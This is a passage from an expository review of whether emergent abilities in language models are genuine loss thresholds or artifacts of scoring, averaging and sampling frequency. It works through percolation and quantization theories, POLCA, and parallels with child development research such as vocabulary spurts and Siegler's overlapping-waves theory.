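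The three models' scores also fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, though on most tasks they fell on different curves when plotted against compute. Du and colleagues found that the small model needed more text to reach a given loss, but then did about as well as a larger one. The larger model should have done better if size itself produced the ability, for example because a problem needed more layers than a small network has. Equal scores at equal loss suggest that any threshold lies in what the model has learned about text. The many checkpoints also fill the gaps between sizes that made the older evidence hard to interpret.

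Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability accordingly, as one that is absent at a higher loss and present at a lower one. If η is the threshold loss and loss falls with the number of weights N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the lowest loss that any model could reach and N₀ and α are constants, then the ability should appear at

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose that L∞ is 1.7, that a model with 1 billion weights has a loss of 2.7, and that the excess over 1.7 halves with every tenfold increase in size. A threshold of 2.2 then corresponds to 10 billion weights and a threshold of 2.1 to about 21 billion. An error of 0.1 in the threshold loss would make the forecast wrong by a factor of about two, even if everything else were right.

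Later work has supported the link between loss and ability. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested models that learned to recall earlier parts of a sequence. Larger models acquired each ability after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes did so at about the same loss, near 0.065 for one ability and slightly above 0.1 for another. The smallest model was an exception on one measure, switching at a loss about 0.02 higher. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss tracked ability across different sizes, architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens, as long as the training data stayed the same. Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2 likewise applies only to their own mixture of text.

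### The four-option baseline

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise only near the threshold, as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, who had used that score to make jumps disappear.

For a question with four options, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. If each letter is right equally often, a model that always answers A with complete confidence scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its error without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues found that their models scored no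 better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold, so the early improvement probably came from the models becoming less overconfident.

They suspect the same thing happened in Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring of LaMDA. If the published Brier scores are averages over the options, only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks shown. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) defends Du and colleagues on similar grounds, arguing that crossing a baseline from below can matter in practice even if the curve is continuous.

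The case for a threshold at a loss of 2.2 has some weaknesses. GSM8K had only an exact-match score, so p^L might explain its long flat stretch. The four tasks are two kinds of task, each in two languages, which makes their agreement less surprising. Two other model families, Pythia and LLaMA, confirmed that loss predicts scores in general, but Du and colleagues couldn't use either to check the threshold, because Pythia never scored above chance on MMLU or GSM8K and LLaMA's checkpoints were not public. The scores also climbed gradually once they rose above chance, so the evidence supports a bend in the curve rather than a jump.

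### Why the wrong options matter

The probability a model gives the right answer usually improves smoothly, but it may not be enough to forecast a multiple-choice score, because the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. For example, a model that gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4 will answer correctly if it gives each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 0.5.

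*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, measured how much this harms predictions. They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On a set of school science questions called ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy followed compute even less closely, and using the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation.

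Using more questions doesn't remove the problem. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another changes the answer only if one of them is close in probability to the right option, so these shifts don't cancel out the way random errors would. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. It is therefore unclear whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

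In Wei and colleagues' three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as LaMDA grew, then separated at about the size where accuracy improved. It makes sense that wrong answers would also become more probable at first, because a model that learns that a question calls for a city will raise the probability of every city on the list before it learns which one is right.

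Believers in thresholds can reasonably say that the ability is telling right answers from wrong ones, and that it starts when the two curves separate. On this view, the log-probability of the right answer is smooth because it measures something else. Skeptics can reply that two smooth curves may separate or cross without any abrupt change in the model. Still, the result undermines the simplest form of the metric argument, because a smooth curve for the right answer doesn't show that a model is getting better at choosing it.

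### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A score can also stay at chance because opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel out. Wu and Lo found these trends in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested 56 models and ranked the questions in each test by how well the models below the jump did on them. The overall score began to rise at about the point where scores on the easy questions recovered from a temporary decline.

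One of the hard MMLU questions shows what might be happening. Models choose from four ways to complete a sentence about where, by the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow. Smaller models gave the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of only 18%. They gave 29% to the same phrase with hot and cold reversed, which would be right without the "doesn't", so they seem to have ignored the negation. Like the five-year-old who judges the glasses by height, they did worse than chance by following a rule that works elsewhere.

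The easy questions are less convincing. One of the easiest is roughly what share of Americans favored the Social Security Act in 1935, which is not common knowledge. It counts as easy because small models put the most probability on the right answer, 90%. Small models may therefore have gotten some questions in this group right through a habit of guessing, and the later decline may only mean that the habit faded. The grouping is also partly circular, because the same small models' results define the difficulty groups and form the early part of each curve. When Wu and Lo used accuracy instead of their continuous score, the later recovery on hard questions mostly disappeared.

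They used the pattern to make forecasts. Using only models from before the jump, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, averaged the two, and converted the result into accuracy. For MMLU, this predicted the rise, which a standard S-shaped fit to the overall score missed. But they chose the types of curve after seeing the pattern, and more flexible curves gave poor forecasts. Three tasks without a jump also lacked the opposing trends, so using the method requires some sign that it suits the task.

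If Wu and Lo are right, the flat stretch that Wei considered uninformative can contain early signs of a jump. Their result also complicates Du and colleagues' evidence, because an average probability of 25% could mean that a model has learned nothing, or that it has learned useful and misleading things equally.

### A theory of why a threshold could exist

None of this evidence explains why steady training would produce a threshold. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation and a stricter definition of emergence. They call a capability emergent if performance on a task improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve together, and the model simultaneously learns some structure in the data that makes those tasks easier. The last two conditions are close to the concurrence and structure that psychologists required of a stage.

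They tested the definition on an artificial language, so they would know what structure there was to learn. It had a grammar and restrictions on which words could go together. A man could walk or be tall, for example, but a telephone couldn't walk. There were 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes, and each noun went with a random 15% of the properties in its class. A small model learned to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones, and write sentences containing given words. It received fresh sentences at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorize, which ruled out grokking in the usual sense.

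After about 100 steps, the model was producing grammatical sentences. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together, with accuracy rising from almost zero to almost perfect. Shortly afterward, it got better at unscrambling and at writing with given words. For some time, it matched nouns with descriptions only slightly more often than the 10% it would score by picking one of the ten classes at random. Then this score climbed too, eventually reaching 30–35%. Memorizing the pairs it had seen could have produced 20% at best, so the model must have been inferring pairs it had never seen.

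The theory concerns this last change. In it, each noun and property is a dot, and each pair seen in training is a line between two dots. If the model has seen that a lawyer walks, a man walks, and a man is stoic, there is a path from "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walk" and "man". The model might then infer that a lawyer can be stoic. If it has seen only telephones ring, no path connects "lawyer" to "ring".

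With few lines, the dots form small separate clusters and the model can infer very little. As lines accumulate at random, there comes a point where the small clusters begin to join into one that contains a large share of all the dots. Physicists call this percolation. With E nouns and K properties, it happens when the number of lines reaches roughly

√(E × K)

For 100 nouns and 400 properties, the threshold is 200 lines out of a possible 40,000, or 0.5%. Each line adds the same amount of information, but a line added near the threshold can connect two clusters and make many new inferences possible at once.

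The largest cluster starts from almost nothing at the threshold and then grows in proportion to the distance past it. A true threshold can therefore produce a continuous curve with a bend in it rather than a vertical jump. Du and colleagues saw roughly this shape at a loss of 2.2.

Lubana and colleagues tested the formula by changing the number of properties. If the theory is right, four times as many properties should double the training needed to reach the threshold. The point at which the model began to generalize about descriptions moved with the square root of the number of properties, whether the researchers measured correct pairings or the probability of valid words. The point at which it learned grammar did not move, as expected for a separate structure.

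Unscrambling did not follow the formula, although it was one of the tasks that the shared structure was supposed to help. Its threshold grew as the number of properties to the power of 1.5, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when the researchers doubled the number of nouns. They have no explanation for this. The theory is also much easier to apply to a language whose rules someone wrote down than to ordinary text, where nobody has identified a web of concepts whose connection would explain the rise on MMLU.

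*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that some supposedly emergent abilities break down into memory, knowledge of language, and in-context learning, which is the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. If in-context learning is behind many of the jumps, this would be a typical case of emergence under Lubana and colleagues' definition, because one newly learned skill would be improving many tasks. The definition therefore helps answer the common objection that the individual abilities were never emergent.

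### The jumps that remain after rescoring

The best-known examples do not all survive, and some depend on the choice of continuous score.

| Case | Rescored by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic | Token edit distance | Improves steadily |
| Naming films from emoji | Success rate over many attempts | Predictable from small models |
| Persian questions, 56 models | Probability of the right answer among the options | Improves smoothly |
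| BIG-Bench arithmetic, 56 models | The same | Still rises sharply |
| BIG-Bench arithmetic, 56 models | Probability of the right answer among all possible outputs | Improves smoothly |
| MMLU, 56 models | Both probabilities | Still rises sharply |
| MMLU and C-Eval, three models | Probability of the right option | Still leaves chance near a loss of 2.2 |
| Phonetic transliteration, LaMDA | Loss on the correct answer | Still bends sharply |

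MMLU is the strongest case because the rise appears under several scores, in both Wu and Lo's collection of models and Du and colleagues' checkpoints. Arithmetic is ambiguous because it jumps when the score measures how well the model distinguishes the right answer from the alternatives, but not when it measures the right answer's overall probability. Wu and Lo prefer the first score because it follows accuracy more closely, but that may also be why it shows the jump.

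*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that when the same small model was trained many times with different random seeds, the runs split into a successful and an unsuccessful group, even under a continuous metric. A smooth change hidden by strict scoring would not produce that result. No one has run a comparable test on MMLU, because training dozens of large models that differ only in their seed would be extremely expensive.

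## The case that smooth curves hide many small jumps

The first two positions could both be right if they describe different levels. A third view is that a model learns each small skill suddenly but learns a great many of them at different times, so its overall loss falls smoothly. Scores would then jump on a test that depends on one skill, or on several learned together, and rise steadily on a test that draws on skills learned throughout training.

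### What an average hides

Suppose ten children are learning to solve a kind of puzzle. Each goes from never solving it to always solving it in a single session, the first child in session 1, the second in session 2, and so on. The group's average success rate rises by 10 percentage points per session. In a second group of ten, every child improves by 10 points per session, so the average is the same as the first group's after every session. After session 5, both averages are 50%, but in the first group five children always succeed and five always fail, while in the second all ten succeed half the time.

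For learners who switch all at once, the average depends only on when they switch:

average at time t = share of learners who have switched by time t

If the ten children switch in sessions 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, 29, 37 and 46, the average rises quickly and then levels off like a typical learning curve, even though no child's learning slowed down. If they all switch in session 6, the average jumps. McMurray's vocabulary formula works the same way, with words in place of children.

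*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts that in 1956 the psychologist William Estes warned that infinitely many kinds of individual curve could produce the same average, and concluded that averaged data generally can't reveal how individuals learn. According to the review *Slow or sudden*, early researchers debated whether animals learn by trial and error or by testing hypotheses, and Krechevsky was already insisting in the 1930s that they study each animal individually. A smooth group curve would make the animals seem to have learned by trial and error even if each one had suddenly found the correct hypothesis.

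In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual animals in several standard experiments, including pigeons learning to peck a lit key and rabbits learning to blink at a signal. Most animals jumped abruptly from untrained to roughly trained levels of responding, so the familiar gradual curve came largely from averaging across animals. They also noted that the underlying learning could still be gradual, if some hidden strength builds up and produces a response only once it crosses a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues make essentially the same argument about metrics.

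Not every animal fits this account. In *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, Harris (2011) followed their suggestion and fitted a separate curve to each animal, in this case rats learning to approach a food dispenser. The rats often started responding late, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually. So although averaging can hide jumps, a smooth average doesn't prove that the individual curves contain them.

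Averaging can also turn one kind of smooth curve into another. Suppose each learner's errors shrink exponentially, as e^(−rt), but some learners have a higher rate r than others. The fast learners soon stop making errors, so the slow ones increasingly determine the average. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the average error is

∫ e^(−rt) · e^(−r) dr = 1/(1 + t), with r running from 0 to infinity

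which approaches a power law, although no individual follows one. A simulation study that *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes found that averaging tends to produce power-like curves from many kinds of individual curve, and *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) extends the mathematics. The loss of language models also falls roughly as a power law, so the shape of that curve says little about how a model learns any particular thing.

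### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the third view into a mathematical theory. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law. The k-th most common quantum then matters for a share of tokens equal to

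p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the sum 1 + 2^−(α+1) + 3^−(α+1) + …, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each token depends on just one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] · n^−α

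If α = 1, the most common quantum matters for 61% of tokens, the second for 15% and the third for 7%.

| Quanta learned | Tokens still missing their quantum | Reduction from the next quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15 points |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006 points |

Every quantum arrives suddenly, but after the first few, each one changes the average too little for anyone to notice.

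Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of weights. A model with ten times as many weights can then hold ten times as many quanta, and the loss that learning more quanta would remove falls as N^−α, where N is the number of weights. If a model also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, then rarer quanta require more text, and this removable loss falls more slowly with data, as D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data. With α = 1, ten times as many weights cuts the removable loss by a factor of ten, while ten times as much data cuts it by a factor of about three.

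The researchers tested the idea by training small networks on 500 made-up tasks. Each input was a string of 600 ones and zeros, the first 500 of which indicated the task. The network had to say whether three particular digits among the other 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned individual tasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built both the separate tasks and the power law into the data.

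Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging across tasks smooths the loss curve. They trained a network on 64 similar tasks, and the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median task's own drop. They also trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining a part of its own with a part shared with other tasks. The loss on one of these tasks fell when the network learned the first part, stayed level for a while, then fell again when it learned the second. If a task had many parts instead of two, these separate drops would look like one smooth decline.

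They also dropped the assumption that frequency alone determines the order. A network that has to compute x⁸ will probably find it easier if it can already square a number. They therefore estimate the time needed to learn a quantum as

T ∝ κ / p

where p is how often the data calls on the quantum and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. When advanced tasks were only slightly more common than the basic tasks they built on, networks learned the basic ones first. When the advanced tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route, much like Berndt's child who memorizes the times tables before learning to add. The order in which a model acquires skills may therefore reflect its training data as much as any logical relation between the skills.

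The theory could also explain why some benchmark scores jump while others don't. According to Michaud and colleagues, performance on a task improves suddenly if it depends on one quantum or on several learned close together, and gradually if its quanta are learned far apart. They suggest that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often the skill behind it would help to predict the training text. Researchers would first have to identify that skill.

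### Looking for quanta in language models

Language models fit the theory less neatly than the made-up tasks do. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many.

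The polygenic tokens could be a serious problem for the theory. If a token can depend on any number of quanta, the theory can fit almost any falling curve, including one with no discrete steps behind it. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. In the toy tasks, loss was near zero on learned tasks and high on unlearned ones, but the losses on real text did not form two such groups.

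Even the sudden drops might be noise, because there was only one training run for each model size. If a coin toss decided whether a token's loss was high or low at each of seven sizes, 6 of the 128 possible patterns would show a single clean switch from high to low. Among 10 million tokens, about 470,000 would then look monogenic by chance. Real losses aren't coin tosses, but striking examples from a collection that large prove little. Several runs per size would show whether the same tokens always drop at the same size.

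Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they computed the gradient, which describes how the loss on a token would respond to a small change in each weight. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that the model was probably using the same internal parts for them. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing sequences of numbers. The theory predicted that group size would fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The measurement is consistent with the prediction, but also with any exponent from −1.04 to −1.44, a range over which α varies tenfold.

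*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts quite accurately how the loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training. The paper's alternative is a "domino" model, in which a network starts learning some skills only once it has finished learning others. This model also treats skills as discrete, so the two theories differ in the order and timing of the steps. Both fail if the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k, as word frequencies are under Zipf's law, because they then predict that larger models gain nothing.

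### Splitting the loss by example and direction

If many skills help predict a token, its loss curve can look smooth even when the model learns each skill abruptly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate the skills' contributions with a method called POLCA, which breaks down the change in loss by example and by direction.

A direction here is a particular way of changing all the weights together. Just as a walk to the northeast combines a northward part with an eastward part, a training step combines movements in many directions at once. For a token x and a direction b, POLCA estimates

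change in loss ≈ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

and adds a correction for curvature. The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints. They added up the changes over training to get one curve for each token in each direction, then grouped tokens whose curves in the same direction had similar shapes. A token could therefore belong to different groups in different directions.

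They first trained a small model with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the thousands, hundreds, tens and ones, but did not separate out the digits that required carrying a 1. At most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. This is little better than picking tens and hundreds digits at random, since about half of those digits receive a carry in random sums. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best group involved a carry, and the group contained 74% of the relevant carries, not counting digits that the grouping method had set aside as outliers.

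They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the method separated noun phrases that rename something, as in "Paris, the capital", from similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. The curves for these two kinds of phrase moved in opposite directions, so a change that helped with one tended to hurt the other. Grouping by the ordinary loss found only a simpler skill, continuing nouns that span several tokens.

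A method that searches thousands of curves for matching shapes will find some in pure noise, and Kangaslahti and colleagues took several precautions against this. They discarded directions in which the average loss rose over training, because these probably reflected the weights swinging back and forth. In each remaining direction, they removed the tokens whose loss rose, about half of the total. Their grouping algorithm also sets aside points that belong to no group. They could check the groups better in arithmetic, where they could label every carry without looking at the groups. They also compared POLCA with simpler methods and with randomly chosen directions.

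One group found with random directions was still 90% carries, so most of the success at finding carries doesn't depend on POLCA's directions. But only 3% of the groups found with random directions had what Kangaslahti and colleagues call a hidden breakthrough, compared with 36% for POLCA. They date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most and call it hidden if it comes after the overall loss has leveled off. Even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so the 36% is stronger evidence that the model was still learning specific things late in training than that it learned them suddenly. The researchers report no repeated runs with different seeds and no test on shuffled data, either of which would have helped to rule out noise.

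Mathematically, a smooth curve can be the sum of abrupt ones, and vice versa, so finding a set of abrupt components isn't enough. There must also be an independent reason to think the components correspond to things the model learned. Carrying is a good candidate because anyone who knows arithmetic would have picked it out beforehand. The English groups are less convincing because the researchers settled on many of the descriptions after looking at typical examples.

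Gradual learning can also produce a sudden jump in performance. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learned useful internal features while performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the entire task. Something similar may happen with the attention heads behind in-context learning. The shape of a performance curve therefore doesn't establish whether the underlying learning was sudden or gradual.

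### How often to measure

The spacing of measurements can change the apparent shape of learning as much as averaging can. For *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008), Adolph, Robinson and colleagues asked the parents of 11 infants to record every day which of 32 motor skills, such as crawling and standing, their child had performed. They obtained 261 usable records, each following one skill in one child. Only 15.7% showed a single abrupt change. In the rest, the skill switched between present and absent about 13 times on average. One infant went back and forth between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks.

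The researchers then removed days from the records to imitate less frequent visits. With weekly observations, about half of the variable records appeared to show a single clean change. With monthly observations, 92.7% of all records did, so a psychologist who visited monthly would have concluded that infants nearly always acquire motor skills in one step. Monthly sampling also misdated the start of stable performance by 15 days on average, more often too late than too early.

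Sparse measurement makes a yes-or-no record look more abrupt than it is, but it makes a continuous record look smoother than it is. Adolph and colleagues cite studies in which infants grew as much as 1.65 centimeters in a single day, with days or weeks of no growth in between. Researchers who measured the children every few months saw the smooth curve of an ordinary growth chart.

This could explain part of the disagreement about language models, because the two sides often use different kinds of score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly at checkpoints 41, 43, 44 and 47, and at every checkpoint from 50 on. Testing only every tenth checkpoint would show a single change from wrong to right between 40 and 50. If the loss is measured at those same checkpoints, a sudden drop may look like a gentle slope. Wide spacing can also make skills that the model learned separately seem to arrive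 together, which would look like the concurrence that psychologists expected of a stage.

POLCA needs especially frequent measurements. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 steps of a 10,000-step run. They warn that this may be impractical for large models, and that fewer checkpoints would provide less signal for finding groups. Du and colleagues' checkpoints were close enough to locate a bend in the MMLU curve, but the model could change a great deal over the 43 billion tokens between checkpoints.

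Comparing finished models of different sizes is worse. Even with many more sizes, the comparison would not show how any one model changed, since a model with 70 billion weights never had only 7 billion. If small models get a question wrong and large ones get it right, each model's answer may still have switched between right and wrong many times during training, and the final scores would not show this.

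Adolph and colleagues recommend doing a quick, coarse survey to find roughly when a skill appears, then measuring frequently from well before that date, because coarse surveys tend to place the skill's start too late. Researchers can smooth or thin out measurements that are too frequent, but they can't recover what happened between measurements that were too far apart. Adolph and Robinson (2011), in *Sampling Development*, call the ideal of daily samples throughout the critical period "daunting". For a language model, frequent sampling mainly requires storage and testing.

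### Several strategies at once

The infants who stood on Monday but not on Tuesday are hard to explain with any theory in which a learner either has a skill or lacks it. Adolph and colleagues think the infants were working near the limit of their ability, so they passed the test only on good days. Alternatively, a learner may have several ways of doing something and not always use the same one.

The psychologist Robert Siegler built a theory of development on this second idea in the 1990s. Piaget's stages resemble a staircase, in which a child thinks in one way and then in another, whereas Siegler compared development to overlapping waves. At any age, a child has several strategies for the same kind of problem, and how often the child uses each one rises and falls over the years. A child adding 3 and 5 might guess, count from one, count up from five, or remember the answer, and might use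 a different strategy for the same sum on another day.

The child's average score is then

score = Σ (share of problems on which the child uses a strategy) × (accuracy of that strategy)

Suppose guessing is right 10% of the time, counting 70% and remembering 95%. A child who guesses on 60% of problems and counts on the rest scores 34%. If the shares later become 20% guessing, 60% counting and 20% remembering, the score is 63%. With 20% counting and 80% remembering, it is 90%. The score rises steadily even though no strategy has become more accurate. If the child stopped guessing within a week, the same calculation would produce a jump.

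Siegler found that averaging over strategies can mislead, just as averaging over children can. Children's average solution times had suggested that they always added by counting up from the larger number. When he sorted the problems by the strategy the children had used, that description fit only the problems they had solved by counting up, and they had solved many others in different ways.

Siegler's overlapping waves theory and the quantization model both allow something new to appear suddenly. In the quantization model, a quantum helps on every relevant token as soon as the model has learned it, but in Siegler's theory, a child may discover a better strategy in a moment and then take months to use it regularly, because the old strategies still compete with it. The two groups of English noun phrases that moved in opposite directions look more like competition than simple accumulation. Kangaslahti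 and colleagues suspect that oscillations in the loss come from competing skills. If so, removing the tokens whose loss rose may have made the results cleaner but also discarded evidence about that competition.

A researcher could test the two theories by giving each checkpoint the same addition problem hundreds of times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and sorting the answers by the method shown in the written working. If the model acquires a method as a single quantum, the method's share should rise from almost none to almost all within a few checkpoints. If Siegler's theory applies, old and new methods should coexist over a long stretch of training. The written working may not show how the model reached its answer, so the researcher would also need to check whether each method leaves its own pattern of errors.

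## Which features of a learning curve survive a change of scale

All three positions rest partly on the shapes of learning curves, which depend on how researchers scale the scores and the horizontal axis. Some features of a curve disappear when either scale changes, so an argument based on those features needs a reason for preferring one scale to another.

### Any rising curve can be straightened

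Suppose a model's accuracy at five evenly spaced checkpoints is 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. It gains 10 points, then 38, 38 and 10, so it seems to jump in the middle. Converting each accuracy p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives −3.9, −2.0, 0, 2.0 and 3.9, which lie almost exactly on a straight line. The conversion changes the distances between the scores but keeps their order.

This works for any continuous curve that keeps rising. If the score is y = f(x), then f has an inverse, f⁻¹, and replacing every score y with f⁻¹(y) gives

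f⁻¹(f(x)) = x

which is a straight line. Relabeling the horizontal axis with u = f(x) has the same effect, since then y = u. The reverse also works, so a straight line can become a jump. Raising p to the power L, as exact match does to a model's accuracy on single tokens, is one way of bending a line like this.

The scale of the horizontal axis matters just as much. If a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training steps, it forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis that runs to 100,000 steps, the 20 points gained between steps 100 and 10,000 fall within the first tenth of the plot and look like an early leap. Plotting scores against loss, as Du and colleagues did, can show whether models of different sizes follow the same curve, but the steepness of that curve still depends on how the axes are scaled.

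Some rescaling will smooth any continuous curve, so neither finding one nor seeing a sharp curve on the usual scale proves much about whether a jump is real. Schaeffer and colleagues offer stronger evidence because they didn't tailor a new formula to each curve. Loss is also easier to justify as the measurement scale than most scores, since training minimizes it and the losses on separate tokens add up. But equal reductions in loss may not be equal improvements in arithmetic ability.

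Changing the metric can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model gets ten-token answers either completely right or completely wrong, half the time each, while another always gets exactly nine tokens right. The first scores better on exact match, 50% to 0%, but averages five wrong tokens per answer to the second's one. No order-preserving rescaling can reverse a ranking, so token edit distance measures something different from exact match.

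### A test for the vocabulary spurt

Many psychologists looking for the vocabulary spurt used a threshold to decide what counts as sharp. One influential study counted ten new words in two and a half weeks as a spurt, and found one in 13 of 18 children. A child might learn that many from a good trip to the zoo. Ganger and Brent objected that every child must cross such a threshold at some point to know 60,000 words by age 18, whether learning speeds up suddenly or gradually.

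They wanted evidence of a slow stage, a fast stage and a transition between them. The rate of learning should then have an inflection point, where it increases faster than it does before or after. They fitted two curves to each child's rate of learning y, in new words per day, with x as the number of words the child already knew:

- Spurt: y = a / (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))
- No spurt: y = k₀ + k₁x + k₂x²

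The first is a logistic curve, which climbs from near zero to a steady rate of *a* words per day and is steepest when the child knows *c* words. The second is a quadratic curve, which can speed up or level off but has no inflection point. Each has three adjustable numbers, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

Ganger and Brent's own data came from 20 children, each from a different pair of twins, whose parents kept daily records of the words the children used. They counted a child as having a spurt if the inflection fell between 20 and 90 words and the data were at least 100 times as probable under the logistic curve as under the quadratic. Only four children met both conditions. They then reanalyzed 17 children from the earlier study. Thirteen of these had spurts by the threshold test, but only one did by the new test. They also tested records of another psychologist's daughter and found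 no clear spurt. In total, 5 of the 38 children had a spurt, or 7 counting borderline cases.

That doesn't show that the other children learned gradually. The logistic curve explained 73.2% of the variation in the daughter's data and the quadratic explained 72.4%, so her records hardly distinguish the two. The 100-to-1 rule is also less strict than it sounds. Ganger and Brent computed the ratio as

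(typical error of the quadratic / typical error of the logistic)^n

where n is the number of data points. With 80 points, errors 6% larger under the quadratic are enough to exceed 100 to 1. The formula treats the points as independent, but Ganger and Brent had averaged the twins' rates over nine words at a time, so neighboring points shared most of their data.

### The inflection depends on the units

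The more basic trouble is that rescaling can remove an inflection. The logarithm of the logistic curve is

ln y = ln a − ln(1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

and its slope is b/(1 + e^(b(x − c))), which falls from beginning to end. There is no point at which the slope stops rising and starts falling, so there is no inflection. The same happens if researchers count days per new word instead of new words per day, because

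1/y = (1 + e^(−b(x − c))) / a

is an exponential decline toward 1/a.

To illustrate a spurt, Ganger and Brent drew a logistic curve with a = 1.9, b = 0.25 and c = 45. These are its values at five vocabulary sizes:

| Words known | New words per day | Growth since previous row | Days per new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.013 | – | 79 |
| 35 | 0.14 | 11-fold | 6.9 |
| 45 | 0.95 | 6.6-fold | 1.1 |
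| 55 | 1.76 | 1.8-fold | 0.57 |
| 65 | 1.89 | 1.1-fold | 0.53 |

The child's learning rate, in new words per day, rises most between 35 and 55 words. Percentage growth is highest at the start and falls from then on. The wait for a new word also shortens most at the start. A psychologist who used either of the last two measures would find no inflection in a curve that was meant to be a perfect example of one.

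The choice of horizontal axis can matter too. Imagine a child whose total vocabulary V follows a logistic curve over time, leveling off at K words. The rate of learning is then

kV(1 − V/K)

where k is a constant. Plotted against words known, this is exactly a quadratic, so the child has no spurt under Ganger and Brent's test. Plotted against age, the same rate follows a bell curve, with an inflection on the way up. They used words known because theorists expected the spurt at around 50 words and not at a particular age. This is a sensible way to test that theory, but it doesn't settle whether the child's learning sped up abruptly in time.

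Dandurand and Shultz (2011), in *A Fresh Look at Vocabulary Spurts*, criticized the test for other reasons. It compares only two curves and assumes that each child has at most one spurt, and the fast-rising part of a quadratic can itself look like a spurt. They reanalyzed the same 20 children by smoothing each child's growth curve and looking for periods when learning significantly sped up and then slowed down again. They found between one and six spurts per child, with an average of three. With less smoothing, the average rose to 6.5 and one child had 15. The average of all 20 growth curves showed two spurts that hardly resembled any individual child's.

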